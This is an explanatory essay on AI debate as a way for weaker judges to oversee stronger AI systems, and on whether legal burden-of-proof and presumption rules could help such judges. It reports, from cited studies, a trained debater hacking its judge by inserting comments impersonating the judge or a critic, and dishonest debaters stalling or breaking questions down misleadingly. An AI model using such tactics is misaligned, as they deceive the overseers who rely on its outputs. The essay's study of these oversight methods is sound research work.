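# How a weaker human judge decides an AI debate, and whether burden-of-proof rules help

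## What does the judge of an AI debate have to decide?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two capable AI debaters argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and names a winner. Developers can use the verdict to pick an answer or to train the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared the judge to a jury that must decide between expert witnesses who understand the subject better than the jurors do. Courts help jurors with rules about who must prove what. Whether similar rules would help the judge of an AI debate depends first on what that judge has to decide.

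### Why anyone would want a weaker judge

Developers train AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training makes the well-rated kinds of output more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't, training produces models that sound truthful but may not be.

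Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how much help the human supervisor needs. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling a photograph. They can judge other tasks that they cannot demonstrate, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip. Debate is meant for a third kind of task, where an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice unaided. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define as giving AI systems accurate feedback in training even though human judges have limited skill and time.

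The judge can be an AI instead of a human. In the Google DeepMind post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of AI systems to supply the reward for training the next. They reason that no program can score whether code is maintainable, and that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far too much for people to grade quickly. People would instead write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

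### One debate from question to reward

In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, for the best place to go on holiday. Alice picks Alaska and Bob picks Bali. They then take turns making short statements. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends at a fixed limit, or earlier if one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind. The judge then reads the whole exchange and declares a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever reward one debater gains the other loses, and training pushes each debater towards whatever wins.

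The judge in this example never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because a debate follows only one line of argument through a very large tree of possible points and counterpoints. The theory is that strong opponents will steer towards the point that matters most. Unlike in ordinary conversation, Alice should lose if she drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, because Bali was enough to defeat her first answer. A debater also needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues suspected that human judges would find this unintuitive and might still believe one moving argument from a debater after seeing another refuted.

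Later researchers changed the format. Many assign each debater a side, so one must defend a wrong answer. Others have a proposer offer an answer and a critic look for faults in it.

### The bet on refutation

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who faces an equally strong opponent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues hoped this would hold at every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, but they treated the claim as something to test in each setting. The claim is partly about the judge, because a refutation helps a debater win only if the judge recognises it. They worried that one debater's reply to a popular falsehood might rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

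Their theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, meaning a number that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that fast once someone supplies them, as with a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes both P and NP and is believed to be much larger. A judge limited to a polynomial number of steps can solve problems in P without help, and can handle problems in NP when shown an answer with its supporting evidence. By judging a debate between perfect players, in which the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, the same judge can decide any problem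 in PSPACE.

Having the debaters take turns leaves the judge less to decide. In a debate of two statements, Alice deserves to win on question *q* if ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1. This means there is some statement *x* Alice can make such that the judge *H* finds for her whatever reply *y* Bob makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number and how many lie below half of it. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again. For a number 300 binary digits long, about 300 splits lead to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. This narrowing to one disputed sub-claim is called recursion.

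The theorem shows how much a limited judge could supervise in principle, but not in practice, because it assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy, and Buhl and colleagues still considered it unclear in 2025 whether debate works when the debaters' computing power is limited. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that training may never find a winning strategy for the truthful side, even if one exists. They constructed cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

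The 2018 experiment was small and involved no people or language. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Two search programs had access to the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, the honest program arguing for the true digit and the dishonest one for a false digit. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen in debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, the dishonest program had to name its digit at the start. When it could instead win by getting the judge to choose any wrong digit, the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Naming a digit committed the dishonest program to one answer, but it also let the judge compare two digits instead of ten, so the drop does not measure the effect of commitment alone.

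Debaters could not fake a pixel, so this experiment tested selective evidence but not unsupported assertion. An informal game that people played at OpenAI was closer to an argument, because the players could say whatever they liked. Two players described a photograph of a cat or a dog to someone who could not see it, and each could reveal one true pixel. A player who heard a false claim about a pixel could win by revealing that pixel, so Irving and colleagues treated a refusal to reveal it as an admission that the claim was true. They reported that the honest player usually won, but they ran no formal test.

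### How a judge can be weaker

In both image games, the judge lacked information that the debaters had. Irving and colleagues deliberately gave the debaters an advantage in knowledge rather than reasoning, because in 2018 they had few systems that could reason better than a person. Michael and colleagues did the same with text. Their debaters had read a short story that the judge had not, and could reveal short quotations that the software verified as genuine, which immediately gave the judge some of the missing information.

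A gap in skill is harder to close than a gap in information, because the judge may see everything the debaters see and still be unable to follow the mathematics. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of gap with language models. When only the debaters could read an article, most judges did better with a debate than by answering alone. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also relied on a difference in ability. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and less when the judge must give up an existing belief. Success in a hidden-text experiment is therefore weak evidence that debate will help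 a judge who has all the facts but cannot reason through them.

The judge's time is also limited. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the true answer, and deducted 0.05 for every extra round. Moving from 50% to certainty in the true answer therefore gained one point, the same amount that 20 extra rounds would lose. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies the minimum a judge must read. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to a single step he disputes. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge needs to read about 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate Bob disputes and three to check it. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty gate if there is one.

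To test whether the second debater helps, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. They designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the adviser may mislead the judge and nobody is there to object. Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that an adviser who is wrong half the time by design is probably an easy baseline for debate to beat. They also used open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would itself have chosen. Judges found the adviser about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong.

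### Verdicts and training signals

If someone uses a debate to settle a question, the verdict is the answer they get, and a mistaken verdict makes that one answer wrong. If debate is used to train a system, it can be dropped after training. Irving and colleagues noted that the trained system need only state its answer, without arguing for it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is the variant of RLHF in which an AI model gives the feedback.) One model, Alice, solved a problem, and another, Bob, criticised the solution. A weaker model, which stayed unchanged throughout, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share *r* of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − *r*. When Alice was trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while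 her accuracy fell, because she was learning to exploit the judge's systematic errors, which is called judge hacking. Late in training, nearly all her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when she was rewarded for matching the true answers. Debate thus achieved about 45% of the gain that came from using the true answers, and the improvement lasted through further training.

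Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only Alice's first response when they deploy the system, and accept that Bob, the critic, may lie in training as long as Alice's solutions improve. Such lies would matter more to someone relying on the verdict itself. But even in training, a few wrong verdicts can lead to many more mistakes by the debaters. Lechner and colleagues constructed learning problems in which the debaters succeed after *d* mistakes if the judge is perfect, but *k* corrupted verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* times *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, each corrupted label adds roughly one mistake. These are worst cases, but they are a reason to care about a judge's rare errors.

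### Better argued, true, or proven

In an invented example, a local historian asks when the village mill closed. Alice answers 1896 and explains that the new railway had taken the mill's trade. Bob answers 1903 and mentions a final wage book, but quotes nothing from it. Alice also points out that Bob gave two different dates for the last harvest the mill ground. The mill actually closed in 1903.

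Alice argued better because she gave a reason and exposed a contradiction, but Bob is right. Neither has met the burden of proof, which is the duty to establish a claim or lose. Knowing that a railway took the mill's trade doesn't establish the year the mill shut, and neither does a wage book that nobody produces.

Researchers have asked their judges to decide different things. Irving and colleagues suggested rewarding the agent who "said the most useful true thing", which mixes truth with quality of argument. Michael and colleagues asked for the correct answer, and ranked judges on a leaderboard by the probability they gave it, minus the deduction for extra rounds. Kenton and colleagues, in the 2026 training experiment, told the judge to rule on Alice's final answer and disregard the quality of her reasoning. They acknowledged that a judge who finds a flaw in the reasoning may still have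 to work out the correct answer independently, which is much harder than finding the flaw. Asking whether a side has proved its claim looks easier for a weak judge, since it concerns only what the debaters have put forward. But the historian who finds that neither date has been proved still needs a rule for what to conclude, and lawyers and philosophers have a developed theory of burdens of proof that can help.

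### Two ways to be wrong

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is accepting a wrong answer, as when the judge accepts 1896 because Alice was fluent. A false rejection is refusing a right answer, as when the judge refuses 1903 because Bob never opened the wage book. When two debaters defend the only two possible answers and the judge must choose one, every mistake is both errors, because accepting the wrong answer means rejecting the right one. The judge can make one error without the other when a proposer offers a single answer and the judge may refuse it without choosing another.

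In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) consider false acceptance the worse error in training because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejection only withholds reward from good work. In three of their five pairings of debater and judge, adding a critic cut false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, and false rejections stayed about the same. Debate showed no benefit in the other two pairings.

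If judges routinely reject correct answers during training, they give the model little incentive to be right, because it loses either way. In early runs of the 2026 training experiment, before the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques, Bob won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice had solved it, and her accuracy collapsed. Even without training, a judge who accepts fewer wrong answers may also accept fewer right ones. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues let one debater choose its answer and had an opponent argue against it. Compared with open consultancy, the judges caught far more of the wrong choices but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones.

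## What do burden of proof and presumption ask of a judge?

Courts are often in the same position as the historian who finds neither 1896 nor 1903 proved. A trial must end in a verdict even when witnesses have died and papers have gone missing, so the law decides beforehand which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. That side bears the burden of proof. The law also sets a standard of proof, which is how probable a claim must be before the judge accepts it. Sometimes there is also a presumption, which the judge accepts as true until someone shows otherwise. A judge can apply all of these while still in doubt about the truth, so they might suit a judge who knows less than the debaters.

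### Presumption before any evidence

Scholars usually trace the modern idea of presumption to Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop. In the 1836 edition of *Elements of Rhetoric*, Whately defined a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground" that stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it. He insisted that having the presumption in one's favor is different from being probably right. A court that presumes a prisoner innocent only requires the accusers to make their case before he has to answer. It does not suppose that most prisoners are innocent. It also does not take this prisoner's innocence for granted, or it would have to release him at once. Likewise, people keep the property they possess until a rival claimant proves a right to it.

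Whately compared the side with the presumption to troops in a fortress, who may be strong enough to hold the walls but not to win in the open field. Someone facing an unsupported accusation should therefore deny it and challenge the accuser to prove it. If the accused instead tries to prove his innocence, his evidence will often be thin and may even arouse suspicion, because the audience forgets that the accuser has offered none. The judge of an AI debate could make the same mistake by marking down a debater for a weak proof of something it didn't have to prove.

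Whately also saw a presumption in favour of existing institutions, since change is not a good in itself, and another against opinions that contradict the prevailing view. Presumptions can conflict. A reformer who wants to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change, but can reply that every restriction is an evil, so its defenders ought to show it is necessary. Whately thought common sense would show which side had the presumption. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, considered this a serious gap. Without an account of what justifies a presumption, it is hard to tell which of two is stronger, or how much evidence should overturn one.

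They also recount the logician Alfred Sidgwick's 1884 objection that courts can enforce rules about presumption, but nobody has the authority to do so in ordinary argument. There, the only penalty for wrongly refusing the burden of proof is failing to convince the audience. AI debate is closer to a court, because the researchers who run it write the rules and can make a debater's reward depend on following them.

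Godden and Walton summarise the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account, in which a presumption is a rule for proceeding when information is missing or conflicting and someone still has to act. It has the form "given P, proceed as if Q". The need to act doesn't settle which way to act, so each rule needs its own justification, which may be epistemic, moral or procedural. Godden and Walton add that defeating a presumption normally takes less than proving the opposite. Suppose the historian presumes that a printed parish history is right to say the mill closed in 1896. Bob can defeat that presumption by showing that the book misdates other closures nearby. The date then becomes an open question again, though Bob still hasn't shown that the mill closed in 1903.

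### Producing evidence, persuading and staying ahead

Lawyers use "burden of proof" in several senses, and Prakken and Sartor (2009) separate three of them in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence to make an issue worth deciding. A party that fails to meet this low standard loses the issue before it reaches the jury. The burden of persuasion matters only at the end, when the party that bears it loses unless it has convinced the jury to the required degree. The tactical burden rests on whichever side would probably lose if the trial stopped now. That side is under pressure to say more but has no legal duty to do so.

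In their murder example, the prosecution brings evidence that the accused killed someone and meant to. The defence will now probably lose if it stays silent, so it calls a witness who says the victim had threatened the accused with a knife. This testimony meets the defence's burden of production on self-defence, and the prosecution must now persuade the court that there was no self-defence. It calls a second witness, who says the accused had time to run away. The defence replies that this witness is a friend of the victim. Each move puts the tactical burden on the other side, while the burden of persuasion stays with the prosecution.

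In their contract example, the person suing must show that there was an offer and that the defendant accepted it. If the defendant says she was insane when she accepted, she must persuade the court of that. She loses if the evidence about her sanity is evenly balanced, whereas in the murder trial, balanced evidence about self-defence acquits the accused.

Prakken and Sartor hold that only the tactical burden of proof can shift from one party to the other, since the burden of production lapses once a party has met it and the burden of persuasion stays with the party the law assigned it to. In an AI debate, a debater who says the burden has shifted to its opponent may be right that the opponent needs to answer. But if the judge takes this to mean that the opponent must also prove its side, the judge will decide a close debate for the wrong party.

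A party can also lose an issue by staying silent. Prakken and Sartor report that in Dutch and Italian civil procedure, the judge must accept a factual claim that the other party does not contest, even if nobody has offered evidence for it. They call this the burden of contesting. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, describe the Dutch rule a little differently. In their example, someone who claims that a contract exists must first support the claim with evidence, such as witness testimony, and only then is the defendant's silence enough. An uncontested claim backed by evidence therefore succeeds under both versions, but one without evidence succeeds only under the first.

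### When asking a question is enough

A judge who cannot check a debater's work has to treat much of it as expert opinion. Gordon and colleagues set out the usual form of such an argument: the source is an expert in the field and says the claim is true, so the claim is plausibly true. They list six critical questions that can challenge it: how credible the expert is, whether the claim falls within the expert's field, whether the testimony implies the claim, whether the expert is reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether evidence supports the claim.

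Scholars disagree about what happens when an opponent asks one of these questions. Under one theory, asking the question is enough to make the argument fail until its proponent answers. Under the other, the questioner must first give some evidence of a problem. If an AI debate followed the first theory, a critic could delay acceptance of any answer by asking questions, which takes almost no effort. If it followed the second, a proposer could leave a weakness unaddressed when the critic raises it but cannot demonstrate it.

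Carneades, a formal model and computer program, handles this by sorting the premises of an argument into three types. The proponent must always support an ordinary premise. An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then the proponent must support it. An exception, such as the defendant's insanity in the contract case, counts only if the opponent brings evidence for it. Whoever writes the rules can therefore decide who must produce evidence for each kind of question. For instance, they could reasonably require an expert to produce evidence as soon as anyone asks, but require evidence from anyone who accuses the expert of lying.

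In earlier work, Walton treated presumption as a move in a conversation. One speaker puts forward a claim without proving it. If the other doesn't reject it then, both are committed to it, and anyone who wants to withdraw it later must give a good reason. This lets a discussion proceed without proof of every premise. In their joint paper, Godden and Walton pointed out a loophole: a speaker who asserts a premise has to defend it if challenged, but one who merely presumes it gets the same benefit without having to defend it. The best strategy is therefore to presume as many premises as possible, and an alert opponent should refuse them all. Human speakers may be too polite to do this, but training rewards AI debaters for finding such strategies.

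### How strong the case must be

*A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, by Gordon and Walton, defines four legal standards of proof in a later version of Carneades. The audience, which in court is the judge or jury, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. An argument counts only if the audience accepts its premises and none of its exceptions holds. The weight of the strongest argument that counts in favour of a claim is *w*₊, and the weight of the strongest that counts against it is *w*₋. The rules of the particular dialogue set three thresholds, α, β and γ. The last column below illustrates the standards with α = 0.6, β = 0.3, γ = 0.2, *w*₊ = 0.8 and *w*₋ = 0.4.

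| Standard | What the claim needs | Met in the illustration? |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one argument in its favour that counts | Yes |
| Preponderance of evidence | *w*₊ > *w*₋ | Yes |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Preponderance, with *w*₊ > α and *w*₊ − *w*₋ > β | Yes |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing evidence, with *w*₋ < γ | No |

The claim fails the highest standard because an objection of some weight survives, however strong the case for the claim is. The 2007 version of Carneades includes a stricter test called dialectical validity. A claim fails this test if any argument against it remains defensible. A judge who applied the test to a long AI-written proof would reject the proof over a single plausible objection.

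Only the strongest argument on each side matters in these definitions, so twenty weak arguments weigh no more than the best of them. Gordon and Walton avoid adding up the weights because arguments are rarely independent. They borrow an example from Prakken in which two witnesses give the same account but belong to a group whose members agree more often when they are lying, so their agreement should make the judge less confident. Under these definitions, a judge won't be swayed by the number of arguments alone. But agreement between two witnesses who really are independent also adds no weight, unless the audience combines their testimony into one stronger argument.

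Gordon and Walton also refuse to treat the standards as probabilities. They argue that probability theory needs statistics about how often things occur, and that people resort to argument precisely when they lack such knowledge. Prakken and Sartor are more permissive, noting that much of their analysis would still apply if a judge calculated a probability and compared it with a numerical standard. An AI judge can readily produce a number when asked, but that doesn't answer Gordon and Walton's objection, because the number may be only a guess.

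### How debating competitions do it

In American policy debate, an affirmative team proposes a change to current policy and a negative team opposes it. The presumption is traditionally against the change, much as Whately thought it should be. If the affirmative doesn't give an adequate reason to act, the judge votes for the negative, even if the negative's own arguments are weak. When the negative offers its own plan, judges disagree about who gets the presumption, and some give it to whichever plan changes less.

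In 1966, the communication scholar Gary Cronkhite proposed a different basis for the convention. As Godden and Walton explain, Cronkhite's rule is that whoever asserts must prove, so the presumption goes to whatever position the first speaker attacks. The other side may stay silent until that speaker has made a case that calls for an answer. This version is easier to apply to AI debate, because it is usually clear who proposed an answer to a mathematics problem, even though there is no identifiable "existing policy" on what the answer is.

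Judges in competitive debate commonly treat a claim as conceded if the other team doesn't answer it. Many require the claim to have come with a reason, which is close to the stricter version of the Dutch rule. They also tend to disregard new arguments in the final speeches, because the other team has no chance to reply. The judge still has to consider how much a conceded point matters before deciding the debate. A concession is weak evidence that the claim is true if the other team ran out of time to answer it.

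Judges keep track of the arguments on a page called a flow, which has a column for each speech. They write each answer beside the claim it addresses, so a gap in the next column shows that nobody answered. For the debate about the mill, the flow would show two unanswered points from Alice, one about the railway and one charging that Bob gave two harvest dates. It would also show Bob's wage book with no quotation. A judge who decided from this page would probably vote for Alice, although the mill closed in 1903. In a competition that result would be fair, because the teams argue assigned sides and the judge is rewarding how well they do it. But the historian who wants the date would still have the wrong one, so these conventions can't simply be copied into a method for finding right answers.

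### A threshold from the costs of error

Decision theory is another way to set a standard of proof. Koppl (2018) restates a rule that the legal scholar John Kaplan published in 1968, under which a court should convict only if the expected harm of acquitting exceeds the expected benefit. The same reasoning works for any judge who must accept or reject a claim.

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is right, C_FA the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection. If the judge accepts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA, because the claim is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If the judge refuses, it is *p* × C_FR. Accepting is at least as good as refusing when

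*p* × C_FR ≥ (1 − *p*) × C_FA,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR).

Suppose a false acceptance carries a loss of 3 and a false rejection a loss of 1. The threshold for accepting the claim is then 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. The judge begins with even odds and hears evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is right as if it is wrong. The odds become two to one, so *p* is about 0.67. Accepting has an expected loss of 1 and rejecting has an expected loss of 0.67, so the judge should reject the claim even though it is more likely right than wrong. To reach the threshold from even odds, the judge would need evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is right as if it is wrong.

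The evidence a judge needs also depends on how likely the judge thought the claim was before the debate. At the same threshold, a judge who starts at 0.6 needs evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is right as if it is wrong, while one who starts at 0.2 needs evidence that is 12 times as likely. Two judges with different starting points can therefore reach opposite verdicts even if they weigh the same debate identically and apply the same threshold.

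The legal writer William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. Setting the threshold this way keeps down the total harm from errors, but it doesn't fix how many errors of each kind occur. Suppose a judge considers a false acceptance three times as bad as a false rejection, and so uses a threshold of 0.75. The judge hears 100 claims, and correctly puts the probability of being true at 0.9 for 90 of them and at 0.5 for the other ten. The judge accepts the 90, of which about nine are false, and rejects the ten, of which about five are true. The judge therefore makes more false acceptances than false rejections, even though false acceptances are worse.

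Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, discusses proposals to use the same kind of calculation to set how probable a future crime must be before a court may impose preventive sanctions. The consequences of a mistake are different there, and so is the threshold. An AI debate may likewise need one standard when someone will act on the verdict at once and another when the verdict is a small part of a training signal. Some judges need no threshold because they only report a probability, as Michael and colleagues asked theirs to do. A judge who reports 0.67 can let someone else decide whether to accept or refuse.

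### Two rival answers, or one answer and a critic

When exactly one of the two debaters' answers is right, and a wrong verdict is equally bad whichever debater it favours, the threshold is a probability of one half, so the judge picks the more probable answer. A presumption matters only as a tie-breaker, when the two answers are equally probable.

This depends on one of the answers being right, which researchers can guarantee when they write the questions but the historian cannot. Suppose the historian gives Alice's answer, 1896, a probability of 0.3, Bob's answer, 1903, a probability of 0.2, and all other years a combined 0.5. Alice's answer is better supported than Bob's, but it is still probably wrong. Legal scholars have a related dispute about the standard of proof in civil trials, which lawyers usually describe as a probability above 0.5. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden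 of Proof*, argues that the standard is instead a ratio between probabilities. Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, would have the court judge which party's story is more plausible without using numbers. The historian could pick Alice as the winner by either method and still not be justified in printing 1896 as the date.

Comparing stories has a further drawback when only one side has one. *Trial by traditional probability, relative plausibility, or belief function?* objects that comparison puts pressure on the party without the burden of proof to offer its own story, whereas the law lets a defendant say nothing and still win. Similarly, the critic in a proposer-critic debate may show that a proof has a gap without knowing the right answer. The judge then has nothing to compare the proposer's answer with and can only accept or refuse it, so the rules have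 to specify what happens if the debate leaves the matter in doubt.

If false acceptance costs 3, false rejection costs 1, and the judge starts at even odds, the proposer has to raise the judge's confidence in the answer to 0.75. If the costs were reversed, the threshold would be 0.25, and the answer would stand unless the critic brought the judge's confidence below that. The burden can also fall on the critic when the threshold is high, if the judge starts above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 but the judge starts at 0.9 because the proposer has a good record. The answer then stands unless the critic supplies evidence that is more than three times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right.

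The rules must also cover the critic's individual objections. A critic might allege that the fourteenth step of a proof fails, and give a reason that the judge finds plausible but cannot confirm. If objections work like self-defence in the murder trial, the proposer must then remove the doubt. If they work like insanity in the contract case, the critic must establish the flaw rather than just raise a doubt. Requiring the proposer to remove the doubt should lead the judge to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones, because a right answer can face objections that its defender cannot fully meet. Whately quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that there are objections to a plenum (space completely filled with matter) and objections to a vacuum, though one of them must be true.

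### Fixed presumptions without a reliable prior

The threshold rule requires the judge to estimate a probability, and a weak judge may have no reasonable starting estimate. Someone who cannot follow an advanced proof, for example, may have little idea how often such proofs are right. The rules could avoid this problem by setting a presumption in advance, such as that the judge refuses every answer unless the proposer establishes it.

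Ullmann-Margalit thought presumptions were for situations like this, where information is missing and a decision cannot wait. With a fixed presumption, the debaters know beforehand what they have to prove. The judge doesn't have to invent a number or start each debate with a fresh guess, which might reflect only how confident an answer sounds. If the proposer knows best how it reached its answer, that is another reason to put the burden on it. Gordon and colleagues note that civil courts may give the burden to whichever party has better access to the evidence.

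*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation (2010)* covers a disagreement about whether such rules deserve this much trust. Richard Gaskins, who wrote a book on burdens of proof, is suspicious of arguments that win by moving the burden to the other side, because they turn ignorance into a reason for a conclusion. The evidence scholar Ronald Allen replies that burdens bring order to decisions made under uncertainty. The two positions are compatible if the judge treats "not established" as a sound reason to withhold acceptance but a poor reason to record an answer as false. A training system that gives zero reward to both unestablished and false answers loses this distinction.

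A fixed presumption can work badly when the proposer is right much more or less often than the rule assumes. Suppose the judge must refuse an answer unless the evidence is at least three times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong. This rule is correct if the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before the debate, and accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad as refusing a right one. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, the judge should accept its answers even when the debate reveals nothing, but the rule requires the judge to refuse them. If the proposer is right only 5% of the time, the judge should require evidence that is 57 times as likely if the answer is right. The rule would instead have the judge accept some answers with only about a 14% chance of being right.

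The debaters will also respond to the presumption, and they can exploit it without persuading the judge of anything false. If doubt counts against the proposer, a critic can win by making a sound answer look doubtful. A proposer who gets the benefit of the doubt gains from writing an answer that is hard to examine.

Developers could replace the guess by measuring how often the proposer is right on questions whose answers they already know. But debate is meant for questions whose answers they don't know, and the proposer may do much worse on those. Its accuracy would also change during training, so a presumption that suited the first week might be wrong by the tenth.

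## How have the rules of AI debate assigned the burden?

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI researchers had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who knew less physics, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the resulting rules in *Writeup* in February 2020. The rules cover what a judge should conclude when a debater leaves a claim unanswered, concedes a point or is caught lying. They therefore allocate the burden of proof, although the team did not describe them that way.

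### Why free-text debates failed

The debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their judges. One defended the right answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful conceptual thinking but little mathematics. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage rather than a small statistical edge over a baseline.

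In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, with little other structure. The team initially planned to use crowdworkers as judges, but worried that they rushed. It instead used smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but they were still unreliable.

Dishonest debaters often escaped by keeping attention away from the weak part of their argument. They ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or complained that they were too vague to answer. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what "density varying" meant, then asked the honest debater a new question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters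 had answered, and both sides tended to repeat their most compelling point in slightly different words.

The dishonest side could also control how the judge thought about the problem by breaking the question down in a misleading way, then making claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack this argument than when the honest debater built a case. Whately's advice to an accused person, to deny the charge and make the accuser prove it, may therefore be bad for an honest debater, even one who has the presumption.

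### One round, step by step

The new rules gave both sides the same jobs and made the debate narrow. A round works as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. They write their arguments simultaneously. Each gives two to four supporting claims, and the whole argument, including the claim or objection it supports, must fit in 250 characters.
2. Both debaters then object to each other's arguments, again simultaneously. They can object to particular claims or to the way the argument fits together. They can make any number of objections, but have only 250 characters for all of them.
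3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections they have received. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at.
4. If there are challenged objections, one of them becomes the topic of a new round. Whoever wins the new round wins the entire debate.
5. Each new round uses up one level of a fixed depth limit. Once the limit reaches zero, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides. The judge can read the earlier rounds for context but rules mainly on the last one, by deciding whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it.

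In the team's worked example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To support this, he has to say where the nine are, and he claims that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four. The dishonest debater challenges her objection, so the next round covers only the primes up to 10. He claims that two primes lie between 5 and 10, and she objects that there is only one. The judge can settle that without counting the primes up to 20.

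The first step puts a burden of production on both debaters, including the one who is only objecting. The character limits force them to choose which points to make. A debater who challenges an objection makes the whole debate depend on it, because the judge then ignores who was ahead on everything else. The team hadn't settled who should pick the objection for the next round, so to be conservative they let the dishonest debater pick.

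### What silence and concession count for

Under these rules, a claim stands if nobody objects to it. Prakken and Sartor call this the burden of contesting, in the version where the claim needs no evidence. The rule saves the judge a lot of work, but it is safe only if the opponent would notice a false claim and object.

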